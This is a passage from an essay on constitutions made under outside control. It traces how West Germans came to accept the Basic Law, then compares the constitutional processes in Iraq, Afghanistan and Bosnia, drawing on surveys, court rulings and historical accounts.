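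But the boom does not explain the later pride in political institutions. It was well under way in 1959, when only 7 per cent mentioned them, and it was over by 1978, when 31 per cent did and about a million people were unemployed. The recession of 1966 and 1967 helped the far-right National Democratic Party enter seven state parliaments, but in 1969 the party fell short of the 5 per cent it needed to enter the Bundestag. By then support for the system could survive an economic downturn, unlike support for the Weimar Republic.

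The return of sovereignty in May 1955 has a similar timing problem as an explanation for this support. Merritt found that continued Allied controls bothered West Germans more than anything else about their political situation. Ending the Occupation Statute removed that grievance and let them amend the Basic Law without Allied approval. Yet four years later hardly anyone was proud of the Basic Law, so independence probably made pride possible but did not produce it.

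West Germany also joined NATO in May 1955, which mattered because it offered protection against the Soviet Union. Mathewson (2013), in *An Occupation with Democratization*, compares postwar West Germany and Japan with Weimar Germany and South Korea, and concludes that an imposed democracy is more likely to take hold when it faces an outside threat and the occupier both credibly protects it and provides other benefits. West Germany had Soviet troops across the border and American troops to hold them off, so a party that wanted to overturn the western order had to explain who would defend the country afterwards. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, also puts the East–West conflict first among the reasons for the Basic Law's success. The threat helps explain why nobody overturned the order in the 1950s, but not why support stayed high after the Soviet Union had gone.

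### A court that citizens could use

The Federal Constitutional Court opened in 1951, and from the start anyone who believed the state had violated their basic rights could bring a complaint to it, normally after trying the other courts. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law also let anyone challenge any act of public authority in court. Maier's *Ein Provisorium hat sich bewährt* describes this as a break with a tradition in which the state gave orders and judges could not review some of its actions. West Germans went to court so readily that judges would even review school grades.

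The Court's most influential judgment arose from a dispute that began in 1950, when Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new romance film by Veit Harlan. Harlan had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* in 1940, but a court had acquitted him of crimes against humanity, and he was free to work. The new film's producer and distributor sued Lüth under a provision of the Civil Code against intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals. A Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop. The Basic Law guaranteed free speech only within the limits of the general laws, and the Hamburg judges counted the Civil Code among those laws.

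Lüth complained to the Constitutional Court, which decided in his favour on 15 January 1958. It reasoned that basic rights are primarily defences against the state, but that together they also express an objective order of values that applies to all law, including disputes between private parties. A judge who decides such a dispute exercises public power, and therefore violates a citizen's rights if he ignores those values. So a law limiting free speech could not simply override it, and judges had to interpret the law in light of free speech's importance to democracy.

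Lüth had no commercial interest in the boycott and no power to force anyone to join it. He was speaking about Germany's reputation and its relations with Jews after the Holocaust, which were matters of general concern. The Court thought this was more important than the film companies' profits and overturned the Hamburg judgment.

After *Lüth*, almost any legal dispute could raise a constitutional question. The Allies had asked for judicial review, but not for an order of values that reached into private law. German judges developed that idea themselves, in a case about a citizen's challenge to a prominent Nazi film-maker. The judgment made the Basic Law more of a German achievement without changing its text.

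The government obeyed the Court even when it disagreed. In 1961 the Court stopped Chancellor Adenauer from setting up a national television channel under federal control, because broadcasting belonged to the states. Adenauer told the Bundestag that his cabinet considered the ruling wrong, but then complied. His compliance is better evidence than a poll that the constitution was self-enforcing, because the most powerful politician in the country followed a rule against his own interests.

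A year later the police occupied the offices of the magazine *Der Spiegel* and arrested its publisher and several journalists over an article about the army. Crowds protested, the FDP's ministers resigned, and the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, lost his post after misleading parliament about his part in the affair. These protests fit the theory of focal points better than the 1960 protests in Tokyo do, because the Basic Law explicitly guarantees a free press.

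These events fall in the right period to explain the growth of pride after 1959, but it is harder to establish whether they caused it. Few West Germans could have described the *Lüth* judgment. People bring more than 6,000 constitutional complaints a year, according to *Basic Law at 60*, but only a small share succeed. Nevertheless, people trust the Court much more than the politicians it checks. *75 Jahre Grundgesetz* (Vorländer, Herold and colleagues, 2024) found that in February 2024, 76 per cent of Germans trusted the Court, compared with 36 per cent for the Bundestag and 30 per cent for the government. People who think little of the current government can therefore still feel that the constitution is on their side.

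The Court also protected the Basic Law by banning parties that opposed it. It banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, a year after the party won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony, and the Communist Party in 1956. Election results from later in the decade therefore slightly overstate support for the system, since its most determined opponents could not stand for election.

### New generations and the Nazi past

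Older West Germans must have become prouder of their political institutions. A rough calculation shows that the growth in pride was too large to have come only from people who had grown up under the Basic Law replacing those who had grown up under the emperor or Hitler. About a third of the adults of 1978 had come of age since 1959. If the older two-thirds had still mentioned political institutions 7 per cent of the time, the younger third would have had to mention them nearly 80 per cent of the time to bring the average up to 31 per cent, since (2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 79) = 31. That is close to the American figure and not believable for the young West Germans of the 1970s, many of whom were sharply critical of the state.

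West Germans' views on raising children also changed. Schildt reports a 1951 survey in which 25 per cent named obedience as a goal and 28 per cent named independence. Thirty years later, 8 per cent named obedience and 52 per cent named independence.

Opinions about Nazism changed slowly and unevenly. In American surveys, 53 per cent of respondents considered National Socialism a good idea badly carried out in November 1945, 42 per cent in July 1946 and 55 per cent later (German History in Documents and Images, *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*). *Nationalism Increases*, a January 1953 press report, describes another American survey in which approval of Hitler's regime had risen again. In May 1955, the month West Germany regained its sovereignty, 48 per cent agreed that Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen but for the war.

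In the Allensbach figures reproduced in Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past*, agreement on that question fell from 41 per cent in 1959 to 30 per cent in 1961. The share who disagreed hardly moved, from 42 to 43 per cent, while "don't know" rose from 17 to 26. Many admirers of Hitler had apparently become more careful about what they said instead of changing their minds. Maier puts agreement at 38 per cent in the mid-1970s, so some of them may later have become less careful again.

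Antisemitism declined more clearly. In 1952, 37 per cent of West Germans said it was better for Germany to have no Jews in the country, and 20 per cent disagreed. By 1963, 18 per cent agreed and 40 per cent disagreed. Most of the decline had come by 1958, before West Germans followed the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust.

Public argument about the Nazi past cannot explain why West Germans first accepted the Basic Law, because they accepted it while nearly half of them still thought well of Hitler. This matters for the precedent because it means an imposed order did not need a moral conversion to take hold. The argument about the past probably did more to change what people valued in the order once they had it.

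### Constitutional patriotism

Dolf Sternberger, a political scientist and journalist, called the later attitude "constitutional patriotism". Heinig and Schorkopf (2019), in *70 Jahre Grundgesetz*, trace the phrase to an article for the Basic Law's thirtieth anniversary in 1979. Sternberger thought love of country was older than nationalism and had once meant love of the country's laws and freedoms. In a 1982 speech he quoted the French writer La Bruyère, who had said three centuries earlier that there is no fatherland under despotism. On this view, West Germans could be patriots without a unified nation and without being proud of everything in German history.

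The philosopher Jürgen Habermas took up the phrase "constitutional patriotism" in the 1980s and gave it a stricter meaning. In a passage quoted in *The Constitution, Critical Rhetoric, And Public Argument* (2002), an essay on Japan's constitution, he describes it as a willingness among West Germans to identify with their form of government and with what the Basic Law stands for. Sternberger had meant attachment to a particular free state, but for Habermas the loyalty is to universal principles such as democracy and human rights, of which the Basic Law is one expression. A patriot in this sense will criticise the state for betraying those principles. Habermas's version also requires people to look honestly at their country's past, since they can no longer rely on a story of national victories.

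Both versions overstate ordinary Germans' attachment to the Basic Law. Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach's *70 Jahre Grundgesetz* (2019) found that half the population had no idea how long it had been in force. *Basic Law at 60* cites a survey in which 72 per cent had much or very much trust in the constitution but only 30 per cent owned a copy. SINUS-Institut's *Germans rate their Basic Law positively, but are not particularly enthusiastic* found that in 2024 only 34 per cent said they would celebrate an annual holiday in its honour. Most people seem to trust the Basic Law without thinking about it much.

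Habermas's account of what people value in the Basic Law has better support. Vorländer and colleagues asked people how important nine constitutional principles were for German democracy. Over 90 per cent considered free speech, human dignity and freedom of assembly important. Only about 60 per cent said the same of federalism, the feature the Allies had fought over hardest in 1949.

### The choice of 1990

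The Basic Law was a temporary constitution, but for most of its history few people expected it to end. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows that 37 per cent of West Germans in 1954 expected unification in the foreseeable future, and only 7 per cent in 1983. When the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the promise of a constitution adopted by the Germans in a "free decision" suddenly had practical importance.

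East Germany could join the Federal Republic under Article 23 of the Basic Law, or all Germans could adopt a new constitution under Article 146. Many of the East German dissidents who had led the protests wanted a new constitution, as did some West Germans on the left, including Habermas. East Germany's Round Table, where dissidents had negotiated with the old regime, produced a draft constitution in April 1990, but the newly elected parliament, the Volkskammer, declined even to send it to a committee.

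Accession won mainly because it was quick. Thousands of East Germans were moving west every week, and their economy was failing. Vorländer and colleagues mention the fear that delay might waste a brief political opportunity, since unification needed Soviet consent and nobody knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would stay in power. Accession left West Germany's laws, treaties and membership of NATO and the European Community in place, while a constituent assembly might have reopened them. Many West Germans also saw no point in risking a constitution that worked. On 23 August the Volkskammer voted by 294 to 62 to accede, and Germany united on 3 October.

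The objection is that sixteen million East Germans acquired a constitution they had no part in writing and were never asked about. The unification treaty recommended that parliament consider the question of a new constitution and a referendum. A joint commission of the Bundestag and Bundesrat did so in 1992 and 1993 and proposed only modest amendments. Parliament reworded Article 146 but kept its provision for a new constitution. The historian Katja Hoyer thinks the omission still rankles. In *Will East Germans ever feel at home* (2024), she writes that East Germans have to celebrate "an origin story in which they feel they had no part".

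Defenders of accession reply that East Germans did vote, on 18 March 1990, in East Germany's only free parliamentary election. Turnout was 93 per cent. The Alliance for Germany, a group of parties led by the East German CDU, campaigned for rapid unity under Article 23 and won 48 per cent. Together with the Liberals, who also favoured accession, it had a majority. The Social Democrats, who had leaned towards Article 146, won 22 per cent, and Alliance 90, which represented many of the dissidents, won 3 per cent.

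The 1990 election is strong but incomplete evidence that East Germans accepted the Basic Law. They were voting at once for unity, for the West German mark and against the old regime, so a voter who wanted unity soon but disliked parts of the Basic Law had no good way to say so. MacArthur's control of the agenda had left Japan's Diet with a similarly narrow choice, but the Volkskammer, East Germany's parliament, could have refused. The West German state parliaments of 1949 had voted under an occupation that would continue whatever they decided. In 1990 no outside power required East Germany to adopt the Basic Law, and its elected representatives chose to do so. Even without a referendum, that is the best evidence of consent in the constitution's history.

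### East and west today

Easterners are less attached to the Basic Law than westerners. In the February 2024 survey of 2,989 adults, Vorländer and colleagues asked whether the Basic Law had proved itself as Germany's constitution. Overall, 81 per cent said it had, with 87 per cent agreeing among people who grew up in the west and 68 per cent among those who grew up in the east. If consent at the start produced acceptance, one would expect stronger attachment in the east, because westerners' parents had less choice.

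The authors connect the lower trust in eastern Germany with the political, economic and social upheaval that followed unification. Millions of easterners lost their jobs in the 1990s, and westerners took over many leading positions. The Basic Law had come to western Germany just before an economic boom, but to eastern Germany just before a slump. Support for it seems to have depended more on how people fared afterwards than on how freely they or their representatives had chosen it.

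Even so, few people in either part of the country want a new constitution. The share who favour one fell from 31 per cent in 1991 to 26 per cent in 2009, 21 per cent in 2019 and 15 per cent in 2024. Some of the last drop may come from a change in the question. In 2024 people said whether they agreed that a new constitution should replace the Basic Law. In 2019 Allensbach first told them that the Basic Law came into being "under the supervision and control of the Western powers" and that some people therefore wanted a constitution better suited to German needs. That wording gave people a reason to reject the Basic Law as an imposition, but 54 per cent still said Germany did not need a new constitution. In the east, however, 34 per cent said it did.

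### Amendments and challengers

The Basic Law has lasted partly because Germans have changed it. Parliament had amended it 67 times by April 2023, according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, while Japan had not amended its constitution once. An amendment needs two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat but no referendum. Major changes included the creation of an army in the 1950s, the emergency laws of 1968 and the limit on government borrowing in 2009. Because amendment was feasible, a party that hated a clause could try to change it instead of accepting it or attacking the whole constitution.

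In December 2024 the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to protect the Constitutional Court, after governments in Poland and Hungary had brought their courts under political control. The amendment put the Court's sixteen seats, its judges' single twelve-year terms and the binding force of its decisions into the Basic Law, where a simple majority cannot change them. It also allowed for one chamber of parliament to elect a judge if the other is deadlocked. But the rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority stayed in ordinary law, so a future simple majority could still abolish it.

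The next amendment was more contentious. In March 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending above 1 per cent of national output from the borrowing limit and allowed a fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure. In the new Bundestag, elected that February, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left together held more than a third of the seats, enough to block the change, so the old Bundestag passed it a week before the new one met. Members of both parties had asked the Constitutional Court to stop the vote, but it refused. The procedure was legal, but the AfD could easily argue that the established parties follow the constitution only when it suits them.

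Most people who attack the Basic Law for its foreign origin are on the fringe. The *Reichsbürger* ("citizens of the Reich"), a loose movement of about 25,000 people, claim that the Federal Republic is not a real state, that Germany is still occupied, and that the Basic Law is not a constitution. They often cite Article 146 as proof. In May 2025 the interior ministry banned the largest of their groups, which had declared its own kingdom.

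The AfD usually presents itself as the Basic Law's defender. It has long demanded national referendums and a popular vote on constitutional amendments. In May 2025, the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as extremist, saying that its ethnic idea of the German people violated human dignity. The AfD sued, and the agency suspended the label while the case was pending. By appealing to the constitution and its courts, the party is at least behaving as though most voters respect them. This doesn't show how it would use power, since the Nazis also emphasized legality in 1933.

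Potential AfD voters are less attached to the Basic Law than other Germans. Among people who could imagine voting for the party, 39 per cent told Vorländer and colleagues that they wanted a new constitution. Only 48 per cent said they would actively defend the present one, compared with 78 per cent of the whole population. In an Allensbach poll of early December 2025 the AfD had 25 per cent, which PolitPro's *Current election polls and polling data from Allensbach* (2025) converted into 180 of the Bundestag's 630 seats. It would need 211 to block any amendment on its own.

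## Iraq, Afghanistan and Bosnia: later constitutions made under outside control

In late January 1946, a few days before he ordered his staff to write a constitution for Japan, MacArthur told Allied officials that one forced on the Japanese by bayonet "would last just as long as bayonets were present". He was wrong about Japan. Outside powers have since shaped the constitutions of Bosnia (1995), Afghanistan (2004) and Iraq (2005), and only Afghanistan's fits his prediction. Iraq's constitution outlasted the occupation, although many Iraqis despise the politics it produced. Bosnia's is also still in force, but foreign troops have never left the country.

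### The Japanese and German precedent in planning for Iraq

American officials treated Japan and Germany as models for Iraq before the invasion. In October 2002 American newspapers reported that the White House was studying an occupation like MacArthur's occupation of Japan, with a general in charge in Baghdad. On 26 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion, President George W. Bush said in Washington that many people had once thought Japanese and German culture incapable of sustaining democratic values. After defeating those enemies, he said, the United States had "left constitutions and parliaments". He made the comparison again that September, in a speech that Elkins and colleagues quote, and promised to help Iraq "in the same spirit".

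The precedent influenced policy as well as speeches. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, purged senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs, modeling the purge on denazification. But he copied only part of what was done after 1945. MacArthur had governed through the existing Japanese government, and West Germany had given most of its purged officials their jobs or pensions back by the early 1950s. A week after the purge, Bremer dissolved the Iraqi army. Several hundred thousand men with military training lost their pay, and many of them belonged to the Sunni Arab minority that had dominated Saddam's state.

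Some specialists objected to the comparison before the invasion. John Dower, a leading historian of occupied Japan, warned that Iraq had almost none of the advantages Japan had in 1945, when the emperor endorsed the occupation and Japan's neighbours welcomed it. With hindsight, Elkins and colleagues similarly think Japan's constitution lasted because of the state the Japanese had built before the war and the way they enforced the constitutional bargain afterwards, neither of which an occupier could supply.

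### The interim law of 2004

Bremer at first wanted Iraqis of his own choosing to write a permanent constitution before any national election. In June 2003 Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most senior Shia cleric in Iraq, ruled that the occupiers had no authority to choose who wrote it. He demanded that an elected assembly draft the constitution and that voters then decide on it in a referendum. Shia Arabs make up more than half of Iraq's population, and Bremer could not govern against them. Sistani could therefore refuse him, which no Japanese leader had been able to do with MacArthur.

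The Americans settled on an interim law first and a permanent constitution after elections. The Governing Council, whose 25 members Bremer had appointed, signed the interim law on 8 March 2004. A few of its members had negotiated the text with American advisers, mostly in secret, and Bremer had threatened to veto stronger wording on Islamic law. Five Shia members at first refused to sign because of a clause that let two-thirds of the voters in any three of the eighteen provinces reject the permanent constitution, even if a national majority approved it. The Kurds, who had governed three northern provinces since 1991, had insisted on the clause.

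The political theorist Andrew Arato published a detailed critique later that year. He accepted interim constitutions in principle and admired South Africa's, which the apartheid government and its opponents had negotiated before the first free election. A good interim text can stop whoever holds power from keeping it, give the new order some legitimacy, and let a country learn which rules work before it makes them permanent. But its drafters are unelected, so they have to earn their authority in other ways. They should bring in all the main rival groups, let the public follow the negotiations and respect the law.

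In Arato's view, the Iraqi law failed on every count. The Governing Council had members from each ethnic and religious community, but the Americans had left out Arab nationalists, the more radical Shia and important Sunni religious groups. The public did not see the final text until the signing. The law put few limits on the interim prime minister, and it was so hard to amend that Iraqis could learn little from living under it. Arato did not think occupation made these failures unavoidable. He pointed out that in West Germany, elected state parliaments had provided the basis for an open and fairly independent process.

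Arato's predictions were less accurate than his criticisms. He thought the elected assembly would probably reject a law with so little authority, especially after Sistani had persuaded the United Nations Security Council not to endorse it. The assembly instead followed most of the law's procedures. But the exclusion of Sunni Arabs, which Arato had seen as a central weakness, got worse in 2005.

### The drafting of 2005 and the referendum

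Most Sunni Arabs did not vote in Iraq's election of 30 January 2005. Some were protesting the occupation and the recent American assault on Fallujah, and others feared insurgents. Turnout in Anbar, the large Sunni province in the west, was about 2 per cent. Sunni Arabs, who were perhaps a fifth of the population, won 17 of the 275 seats.

The assembly's drafting committee had 55 members, two of them Sunni Arabs. Under American pressure it added fifteen more Sunnis, who only began work in July. Gunmen killed one of them that month. The interim law set a deadline of 15 August for the draft but allowed a six-month extension. The committee's chairman considered asking for more time, and American officials pressed him to keep to the timetable.

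In August the leaders of the main Kurdish and Shia parties took over the draft and negotiated it in private. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, often attended, while the Sunni negotiators were usually absent. According to a *Washington Post* report that Elkins and colleagues cite, American officials typed up the draft and translated changes from English into Arabic for the Iraqi legislators. The contents were still far from American. Article 2, for example, bars any law that contradicts the established provisions of Islam. The United States controlled the timetable much more tightly than the text, and rushing the process did more damage than any clause the Americans could have demanded.

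Sunni leaders objected most to federalism. Provinces could form regions with their own security forces, as the Kurds already had. Most of Iraq's oil came from the Kurdish north and the Shia south, and Sunnis feared that two rich regions would leave them with a poor centre.

The article on oil did not reassure Sunnis. It made oil the property of all Iraqis and required the federal government to manage "present fields" together with the oil-producing regions and provinces. But it did not settle who would control new fields, and it left the division of revenue to a later law. Elkins and colleagues point out that Shia parties were sure to win the election for the parliament that would write that law, so the delay gave Sunnis little reason to join the bargain. The parties in Bonn had also fought hardest over money, but they settled the matter before they voted.

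Three days before Iraq's referendum, the negotiators agreed, as a concession, that the next parliament would appoint a committee to propose amendments within four months. One Sunni party then dropped its opposition. On 15 October 2005, 79 per cent of voters approved the constitution, on a turnout of 63 per cent.

| Provinces | Main population | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Erbil, Dohuk and Sulaymaniyah | Kurdish | 99% in each |
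| Nine southern provinces | Shia Arab | 95% to 99% |
| Baghdad | Mixed | 78% |
| Kirkuk | Mixed | 63% |
| Diyala | Mixed | 51% |
| Nineveh | Sunni Arab majority, with Kurds and others | 45% |
| Salahuddin | Sunni Arab | 18% |
| Anbar | Sunni Arab | 3% |

In Iraq's referendum, two provinces rejected the constitution by well over two-thirds. A two-thirds no vote in a third province would have defeated it, but the no vote in Nineveh was 55 per cent, twelve points short. The Kurds had demanded this veto for themselves, and it almost let the Sunnis block the constitution. Japan and West Germany never held referendums on their constitutions, so Iraqis had more say over the final text than either people did in the 1940s. But the vote also showed that the Sunnis, one of Iraq's three main communities, had rejected the settlement.

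### Why the Iraqi constitution has survived

Iraq's civil war between Sunni and Shia militias was at its worst in 2006 and 2007. Elkins and colleagues, writing at that time, called Iraq a failure and thought the constitution might even have sped up the country's disintegration. American troops left in December 2011, although some returned in 2014 at the government's invitation. The constitution is still in force and Iraqis have never amended it. In November 2025 they elected their sixth parliament under it. Elkins and colleagues measured a constitution's success by its years in force, and by that measure Iraq's is doing well.

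The Iraqi constitution's survival owes a lot to an arrangement that is not in its text, which Iraqis call *muhasasa*, or apportionment. By convention the president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shia Arab and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Arab, and the parties share out the ministries, with their jobs and contracts. About nine-tenths of the state's revenue comes from oil. Elkins and colleagues rightly saw oil as a prize worth fighting over, but it also gives party leaders a reason to stay in the system, since they lose their share if they leave.

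Two groups have nevertheless tried to leave. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul and much of the Sunni north-west, where many people had lost faith in the government. Iraqi forces retook the territory by the end of 2017, with help from the United States and Iran. In September 2017, 93 per cent of voters in the Kurdish region's referendum chose independence. Three weeks later Iraqi troops seized Kirkuk and its oilfields, and Turkey and Iran backed Baghdad. The Kurdish government then announced that it would respect a Federal Supreme Court ruling that the constitution did not allow secession, and resumed its dispute with Baghdad over its share of the budget.

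The Kurdish retreat fits the theory of self-enforcement, which predicts that a group will back down if it would lose by fighting. It is weaker evidence for the theory because foreign powers helped Baghdad in both crises. Iraq's constitution survived because nobody who wanted to overturn it could defeat the government and the foreign powers that would come to its aid.

Iraq has still not settled the questions left open in 2005. Parliament appointed the amendment committee that Sunnis had been promised but never voted on its proposals. Twenty years after the referendum, it had still not passed the federal oil and gas law. The Kurdish region wrote its own oil and gas law in 2007 and signed contracts with foreign companies, but the Federal Supreme Court struck the law down in 2022. Under the special procedure of October 2005, the voters of any three provinces can still reject an amendment, so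 each community can block changes that the others want.

Ordinary Iraqis get much less out of the arrangement than party leaders do. In October 2019 huge protests against corruption, unemployment and *muhasasa* began in Baghdad and the south. Most of the protesters were young Shia Arabs, whose community had voted almost unanimously for the constitution. Security forces and militias killed around 600 people. The prime minister resigned, but the parties went on dividing up the ministries. Turnout fell from almost 80 per cent in December 2005 to under 45 per cent in 2018 and 2021. Official turnout rose to 56 per cent in 2025, but the register used to calculate it left out millions of eligible people. There is little sign that most Iraqis are attached to the order the constitution created, although low turnout may reflect contempt for the parties more than for the constitution, and some protesters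 demanded only that politicians obey it.

### Afghanistan: the Bonn agreement and a strong presidency

Khalilzad had been ambassador in Kabul while Afghans adopted their constitution, before he came to Baghdad. Lakhdar Brahimi, the United Nations envoy who urged the Americans to include more groups in Iraq in 2004, had chaired the talks in Bonn that began the Afghan process.

Four Afghan delegations met near Bonn in late November 2001, while American aircraft were still bombing the Taliban. The strongest represented the Northern Alliance, the armed coalition that had just taken Kabul with American help. The others represented the exiled king's supporters and two smaller exile groups. On 5 December they agreed on an interim government under Hamid Karzai and restored the 1964 constitution without its provisions on the monarchy. They also agreed that a *loya jirga*, a traditional grand assembly,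 would adopt a new constitution within about two years.

Nobody invited the Taliban to the 2001 Bonn conference, although they still held Kandahar. Few people questioned this at the time, since the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda and were losing the war. Brahimi later said that leaving them out had been a mistake. They had supporters across the Pashtun south, and some of their leaders had been willing to make terms with Karzai. The victors of 1945 had also excluded the Nazi Party from German politics, but the Taliban, unlike the Nazis, had a sanctuary in neighbouring Pakistan where they could rebuild an army.

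Afghans wrote the new constitution with advice from foreign experts. Officials toured the country in the summer of 2003 to ask people what they wanted, but they did not publish a draft until November. The drafting commission had proposed both a president and a prime minister, partly so that leaders of different ethnic groups could share power. Karzai and his ministers removed the post of prime minister before publication.

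The assembly opened in Kabul on 14 December 2003 with 502 delegates, fifty of whom Karzai had appointed. Many Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara delegates wanted a parliamentary system because they expected a Pashtun to win any presidential election. Most Pashtun delegates supported a strong president, and so did the United States, which wanted one reliable partner in Kabul. On 1 January 2004 about two hundred delegates boycotted a vote. Khalilzad and Brahimi mediated between the factions, and the Uzbeks won official status for their language in areas where most people spoke it. On 4 January the delegates approved the constitution by standing up, and no referendum was held.

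Afghanistan's president could appoint provincial governors, police chiefs and a third of the upper house, as well as ministers and senior judges with the lower house's approval. Voters could not choose their own governor, even though local loyalties were strong. The group that lost a presidential election therefore lost almost everything, whereas drafters usually try to leave losers enough power to keep them in the political system.

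### How outsiders settled Afghan disputes

That problem became obvious in 2014, when Abdullah Abdullah refused to accept that Ashraf Ghani had beaten him. US Secretary of State John Kerry flew to Kabul and negotiated a deal in which Ghani became president and Abdullah became "chief executive", a post not in the constitution. The two men promised to call a *loya jirga* within two years to create the office of prime minister, but never did. After the next disputed election, they held rival inaugurations on the same day in March 2020. The United States threatened to cut a billion dollars in aid, and the two men made another deal in May.

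These interventions probably prevented fighting. But Afghan leaders learned to take disputes about power to the Americans, much as Cuban factions had under the Platt Amendment. The public did little to enforce clear rules. Under Article 83, the lower house's five-year term ended in June 2015. Ghani extended it by decree, and Afghans did not elect a new house until October 2018. The date was in the constitution, but it did not become a focal point for resistance. Citizens had little reason to defend a parliament most of them distrusted, in a system that foreign governments financed. By 2019 donors were paying for about three-quarters of public spending. More than eight million people voted in the first presidential election in 2004, but only about 1.8 million cast valid votes in the 2019 election.

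### The collapse of August 2021

The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha in February 2020 and promised to withdraw its forces within fourteen months. The Afghan government did not take part in the talks. About 2,500 American troops were still in Afghanistan in January 2021, down from around 100,000 ten years earlier. In April, President Joe Biden announced that they would all leave.

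The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul nine days later. Ghani fled the same day. The constitution said the first vice-president would take over in this situation, and on 17 August Amrullah Saleh declared himself president on that basis, but hardly anyone followed him.

The Afghan army had relied on American aircraft, contractors and money, and losing most of them in a few months explains much of its collapse. Some defenders of the constitution conclude that a better-planned withdrawal might have saved it. It might have lasted longer, but soldiers and governors in many places surrendered without a fight, often after the Taliban had offered them safety. They seem to have decided that the state would lose and was not worth dying for. Because the constitution gave the Taliban no share in power, it could restrain them only while they had no hope of winning,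 and the American departure gave them that hope.

Afghans lived under the previous constitution for seventeen and a half years, and the Taliban have not adopted one of their own. Their supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, governs by decree from Kandahar. Girls may not attend school beyond the sixth grade.

### Bosnia: a constitution in the annex to a peace agreement

Bosnia's constitution is Annex 4 of the agreement that ended the war of 1992 to 1995, in which about 100,000 people died. American and European lawyers drafted it in English. The leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia negotiated over it for three weeks in November 1995 at an air base near Dayton, Ohio, where American diplomats could control who talked to whom. The Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, bargained on behalf of the Bosnian Serbs, whose leaders faced war crimes charges. The Bosnian Serb delegates at Dayton saw the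 final map only shortly before the closing ceremony.

Bosnia's constitution took effect when the parties signed the Dayton agreement in Paris on 14 December 1995. Representatives of the warring sides approved it in short written declarations, and neither an elected assembly nor the public voted on it. By contrast, the Japanese Diet debated Japan's constitution for months and changed some of it, although it could not have refused it.

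Bosnia's constitution was meant above all to stop the killing, so it gave each side enough protection to put down its weapons. The country has two largely self-governing halves. Serbs dominate one, Republika Srpska, and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats share the other, the Federation. A Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb make up the presidency. The upper house of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five members from each group, and each group can block laws that threaten its vital interests. These protections also let each group paralyse the state.

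Bosnia's constitution reserves three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats for foreign judges, whom the president of the European Court of Human Rights selects. About 60,000 NATO troops arrived to enforce the Dayton agreement, and a European Union force took over from NATO in 2004.

### The High Representative

The Dayton agreement also created a High Representative to oversee civilian matters. The Peace Implementation Council, an international conference, chooses this official, who has never been a Bosnian. At first the job was mostly to coordinate and persuade, and Bosnian politicians blocked almost everything. In December 1997 the Council met in Bonn and agreed that the High Representative could act alone. These "Bonn powers" let him impose laws and remove public officials, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains.

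High Representatives have used the powers hundreds of times. In 1998 Carlos Westendorp gave Bosnia a flag after its parliament could not agree on one. Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials on one day in June 2004 because they had not helped to catch war crimes suspects. The officials could not appeal to an ordinary court. Critics had good reason to compare the office to that of a colonial governor. But the common border service, the state court and many of the other institutions that make Bosnia one country began as impositions, and local politicians might never have created them.

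The Bonn powers also changed how Bosnian politicians behave. A party leader who votes for an unpopular compromise loses support among his own people. If he refuses, the High Representative may impose the same compromise, and the leader can then denounce it. Refusing is usually better for him, so the powers make local agreement less likely even when they produce good laws. In 2006 a reform package that party leaders had negotiated with American help fell two votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the lower house. Parliament has amended the constitution only once, in 2009, to settle the status of the small district of Brčko.

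### The Sejdić and Finci judgment

The ethnic rules bar anyone who does not identify as a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb from standing for the presidency or the House of Peoples. In January 2007 the election commission confirmed to Jakob Finci that he could not stand for either because of his Jewish origin. Finci and Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, both took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights.

Bosnia's government argued that the rules were part of a delicate power-sharing deal that had ended a brutal war. In its judgment of 22 December 2009, the court accepted that they had been a reasonable means to peace in 1995. But it found that the country had since made considerable progress and that there were ways to share power without completely excluding everyone else. The judges ruled by 14 votes to 3 that the rules for the House of Peoples were unlawful discrimination, and by 16 to 1 that those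 for the presidency were. Giovanni Bonello, the only judge to dissent on both points, doubted that the danger had passed and thought a court in Strasbourg should not disturb the settlement that had stopped the war.

Bosnia has still not changed the rules. In later cases the court also ruled in favour of a woman who refused to declare any ethnic identity and a Bosniak who could not run for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska. The constitution gives the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, so the ethnic rules conflict with another part of the same text. The leaders of the three groups would have to agree to any change, and they benefit from the current rules. Roma, Jews and other minorities are too few to force them to agree.

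### International supervision in 2026

In 2008 the Peace Implementation Council set five objectives and two conditions for closing the High Representative's office, and Bosnia has never met them all. The last full holder of the post, the German politician Christian Schmidt, announced his resignation in May 2026. He had used the Bonn powers repeatedly, most controversially to change election rules within minutes of the polls closing in October 2022. Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) attributes his departure to pressure from the Trump administration.

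The outside powers could not agree on a successor. Spahic (2026), in *Europe and US clash over name*, reports that the United States insisted on the Italian Antonio Zanardi Landi, against the wishes of most European Union countries. At the end of June an American diplomat, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative, and he still held the post on 25 November, when Sarajevo Times published *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock extends his Congratulations to all Citizens* (2026). Russia denies that the Dayton agreement allows for an acting High Representative, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026).

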